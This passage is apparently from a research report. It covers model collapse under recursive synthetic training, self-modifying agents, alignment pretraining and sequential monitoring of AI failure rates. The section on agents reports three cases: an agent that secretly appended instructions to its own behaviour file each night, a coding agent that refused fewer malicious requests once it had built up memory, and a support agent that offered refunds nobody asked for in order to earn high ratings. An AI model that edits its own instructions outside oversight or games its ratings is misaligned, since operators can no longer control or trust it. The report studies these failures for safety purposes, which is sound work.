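Shumailov and colleagues tested the same loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue each passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated this for several generations. They measured each model's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The first round of training, on real articles, reduced perplexity from 115 to 34.

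When later generations were trained on no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, the decline in performance was minor. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a very high probability, but also a growing tail of text that the first model would never have produced. Part of the shift toward likely text may have occurred because the models searched for the most probable continuation instead of drawing words at random, which removes variety in every generation.

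#### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't throw away their old data. They found that test error no longer grows without limit if each generation of models trains on the original data plus all the synthetic data so far.

Estimating a mean shows why. Suppose each generation produces 100 values and the spread stays fixed. If new data replace old, each generation adds a new error of the same typical size to the previous one. If the data accumulate, the batch from generation t is only 1/t of the pool, so it adds only 1/t² as much to the expected squared error. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the expected squared error from one batch, and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In the mixture Hardt considered, 10% of every new batch is real, so each generation inherits only 90% of the previous error.

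| Training data in each generation | Squared error after 100 generations, relative to one fit to 100 real values |
|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | 100 |
| 10% fresh real data, 90% the latest model's output | 5.3 |
| All data so far, real and synthetic | 1.6 |

Larger models also accumulate errors when real data are scarce. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) retrained diffusion models, which generate images, on a mixture of fresh real data and their own output. When 10% of the data were real, the generated distribution gradually spread out and diverged from the true one.

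#### Where the dispute stands

Researchers now largely agree about models trained only on synthetic data, for which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls collapse inevitable. They disagree about mixtures of real and synthetic data, partly because they define collapse differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) says a model has collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. By that definition, the model in the example above collapses even though its data accumulates. After 100 generations the pool holds 10,000 values, 9,900 of them synthetic. The error is stable, but the synthetic values have not reduced it, and 10,000 real values would have given a squared error about 160 times smaller.

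*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This and Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result can both be true, because a model can stop improving without getting worse.

*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) considers a model that copies the frequencies of a finite set of outcomes in its latest sample. Such a model must eventually produce only one outcome, but the expected time until then is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution. For a million samples and 50,000 equally common outcomes, that is on the order of ten million generations. Rare outcomes disappear much sooner. An outcome that occurs once per million has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample of a million, in which case the model can never produce it.

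*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the model, maximum-likelihood training on accumulated data avoids collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of samples per generation needs to grow only slowly with the number of generations. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast, even when the same method would learn correctly from real data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists three factors that earlier work found to matter: the quality of the first model, the share of real data kept, and how the sample size changes. A developer knows the first model's quality and the sample sizes but may not know how much of the web is synthetic, and so can't be sure which forecast applies.

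### Agents that rewrite their own memory and tools

Some agents change after release without retraining, by saving notes on past tasks, writing tools for later use or editing their own instructions. Sheth and colleagues relay a report about OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's computer. In the report, an agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing how it should behave, and its owner noticed the change in behaviour two weeks later. Users can also install add-ons that let the agent alter its prompts and memory without asking. Results from safety tests run before such changes may no longer apply.

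Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of change in *Your Agent May Misevolve* by comparing agents before and after four kinds of self-modification: further training of the model, accumulated memory, new tools, and changes to the workflow. In one experiment, they gave a coding agent malicious coding requests before and after it had built up a memory of its own past work. The share of requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

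The model's weights were the same in both tests. A forecaster who had seen one harmful success in 160 requests (0.6%) would have put the true rate below about 3.5% with 95% confidence. That bound would have been valid for the agent without its memory, but too low by a factor of six once the agent was working with its memory. The rate probably rose because a memory full of completed tasks makes completing the next one seem normal. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules restored only some of the refusals.

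An agent can also learn a shortcut from its memory. In another of their examples, a customer-service agent learned from its records that refunds went with high ratings, and began offering refunds nobody had asked for. This resembles the chatbots that learned to please their raters, but what this agent learned is stored in a file that the owner can read and delete.

These experiments show that safety can decline quickly through ordinary use. They don't yield a rate of decline that a forecaster could apply elsewhere, because the result depends on what the agent remembers. An agent whose memory contained many refusals might become more cautious.

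### Forecasts about AI that become training data

Forecasts about AI systems can also influence those systems, because language models learn from text that includes predictions of how AI will behave. If a model takes such text as a description of itself, a prediction of misbehaviour could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying how much of the training text discussed AI systems that behave well or badly. They measured how often each model chose the misaligned action in written scenarios. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made misaligned choices more common. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their rate from 45% to 9%. Later training to be a helpful assistant weakened these differences but didn't remove them.

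The experiment supports a causal effect, because the researchers controlled the text. It is weaker evidence about the effect of any actual forecast, because the synthetic documents were far more concentrated than ordinary writing about AI, which is a tiny part of a training set, and because choosing an answer in a scenario is easier than acting on it over a long task. The result also doesn't mean that researchers should stop publishing warnings. A developer can filter such text out of the training data or outweigh it with other text, but the people who need the warning have no substitute for it.

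### Monitoring instead of forecasting once

If a system keeps changing, its operator can measure it continually instead of relying on a single forecast. But an ordinary statistical test is valid for only one look at the data. Someone who runs a test at the 5% significance level every day on a system that hasn't changed will eventually get a false alarm.

A sequential test stays valid however often the results are checked. One version works like a series of bets against the claim that the chance of failure is at most 1% on each new case, whatever has happened before. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money, doubles it after each failure and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 after each success. If the claim is true, the money can't grow on average, since 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1/20, or 5%. The operator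 can therefore check after every case and raise the alarm at 20 units, with at most that chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The guarantee doesn't require exchangeable cases or a fixed distribution. An agent may choose its own tasks and learn from them, as long as its chance of failure on the next one stays at or below 1%. The cost is delay:

| True failure rate from the start | Average number of cases before the alarm | Average number of failures by then |
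|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 830 | 17 |
| 5% | about 130 | 6 or 7 |
| 10% | about 55 | 5 or 6 |

Later changes take longer to detect, because the monitor loses money while everything is normal. After 1,000 cases at a 1% failure rate, it typically has about 4% of its original unit left, and detecting a rise to 2% then takes about 1,600 further cases. The operator can avoid this by topping the money back up to one unit whenever it falls below that, but the monitor will then eventually raise a false alarm. If the operator also moves the alarm level to 10,000 units, false alarms come at least 10,000 cases apart on average, and a rise to 2% takes up to about 2,400 cases to detect.

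Rare failures are much harder to monitor. If the failure rate has already risen from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 when monitoring starts, detecting the rise takes about 840,000 cases. About 17 failures would occur among those cases, so the alarm would come too late if a single failure would be a disaster.

The test also requires a record of which cases failed. Wisconsin learned whether an eighth-grader had graduated on time only after four years, so any alarm would have come at least that late. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that operators without outcomes often monitor the inputs instead, and that a shift in the inputs doesn't show whether the model has become worse. They propose reproducing the observed shift in older data with known outcomes and measuring the model's performance on that data. This can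 estimate the damage before the new outcomes arrive, but it can't detect a change in how people respond to the model, because the old outcomes predate that change.

An alarm doesn't identify the cause or the people affected. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers follow-up tests to find which subgroups a model now serves worse and whether their inputs or their outcomes changed. The tests don't establish whether the model caused the change. The operator also has to choose the right quantity to monitor. In the radiotherapy example, monitoring deaths would have triggered an alarm, but monitoring AUC would not have.

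Unlike hospitals, operators of self-modifying agents can run tests in which failure does no harm. If the coding agent's owner had kept sending it malicious requests in a sandbox, the monitor described above would have raised the alarm about 25 requests after the memory was in place. But an agent that edits its instructions every night can change between tests, so the owner would need to repeat the test after each edit.
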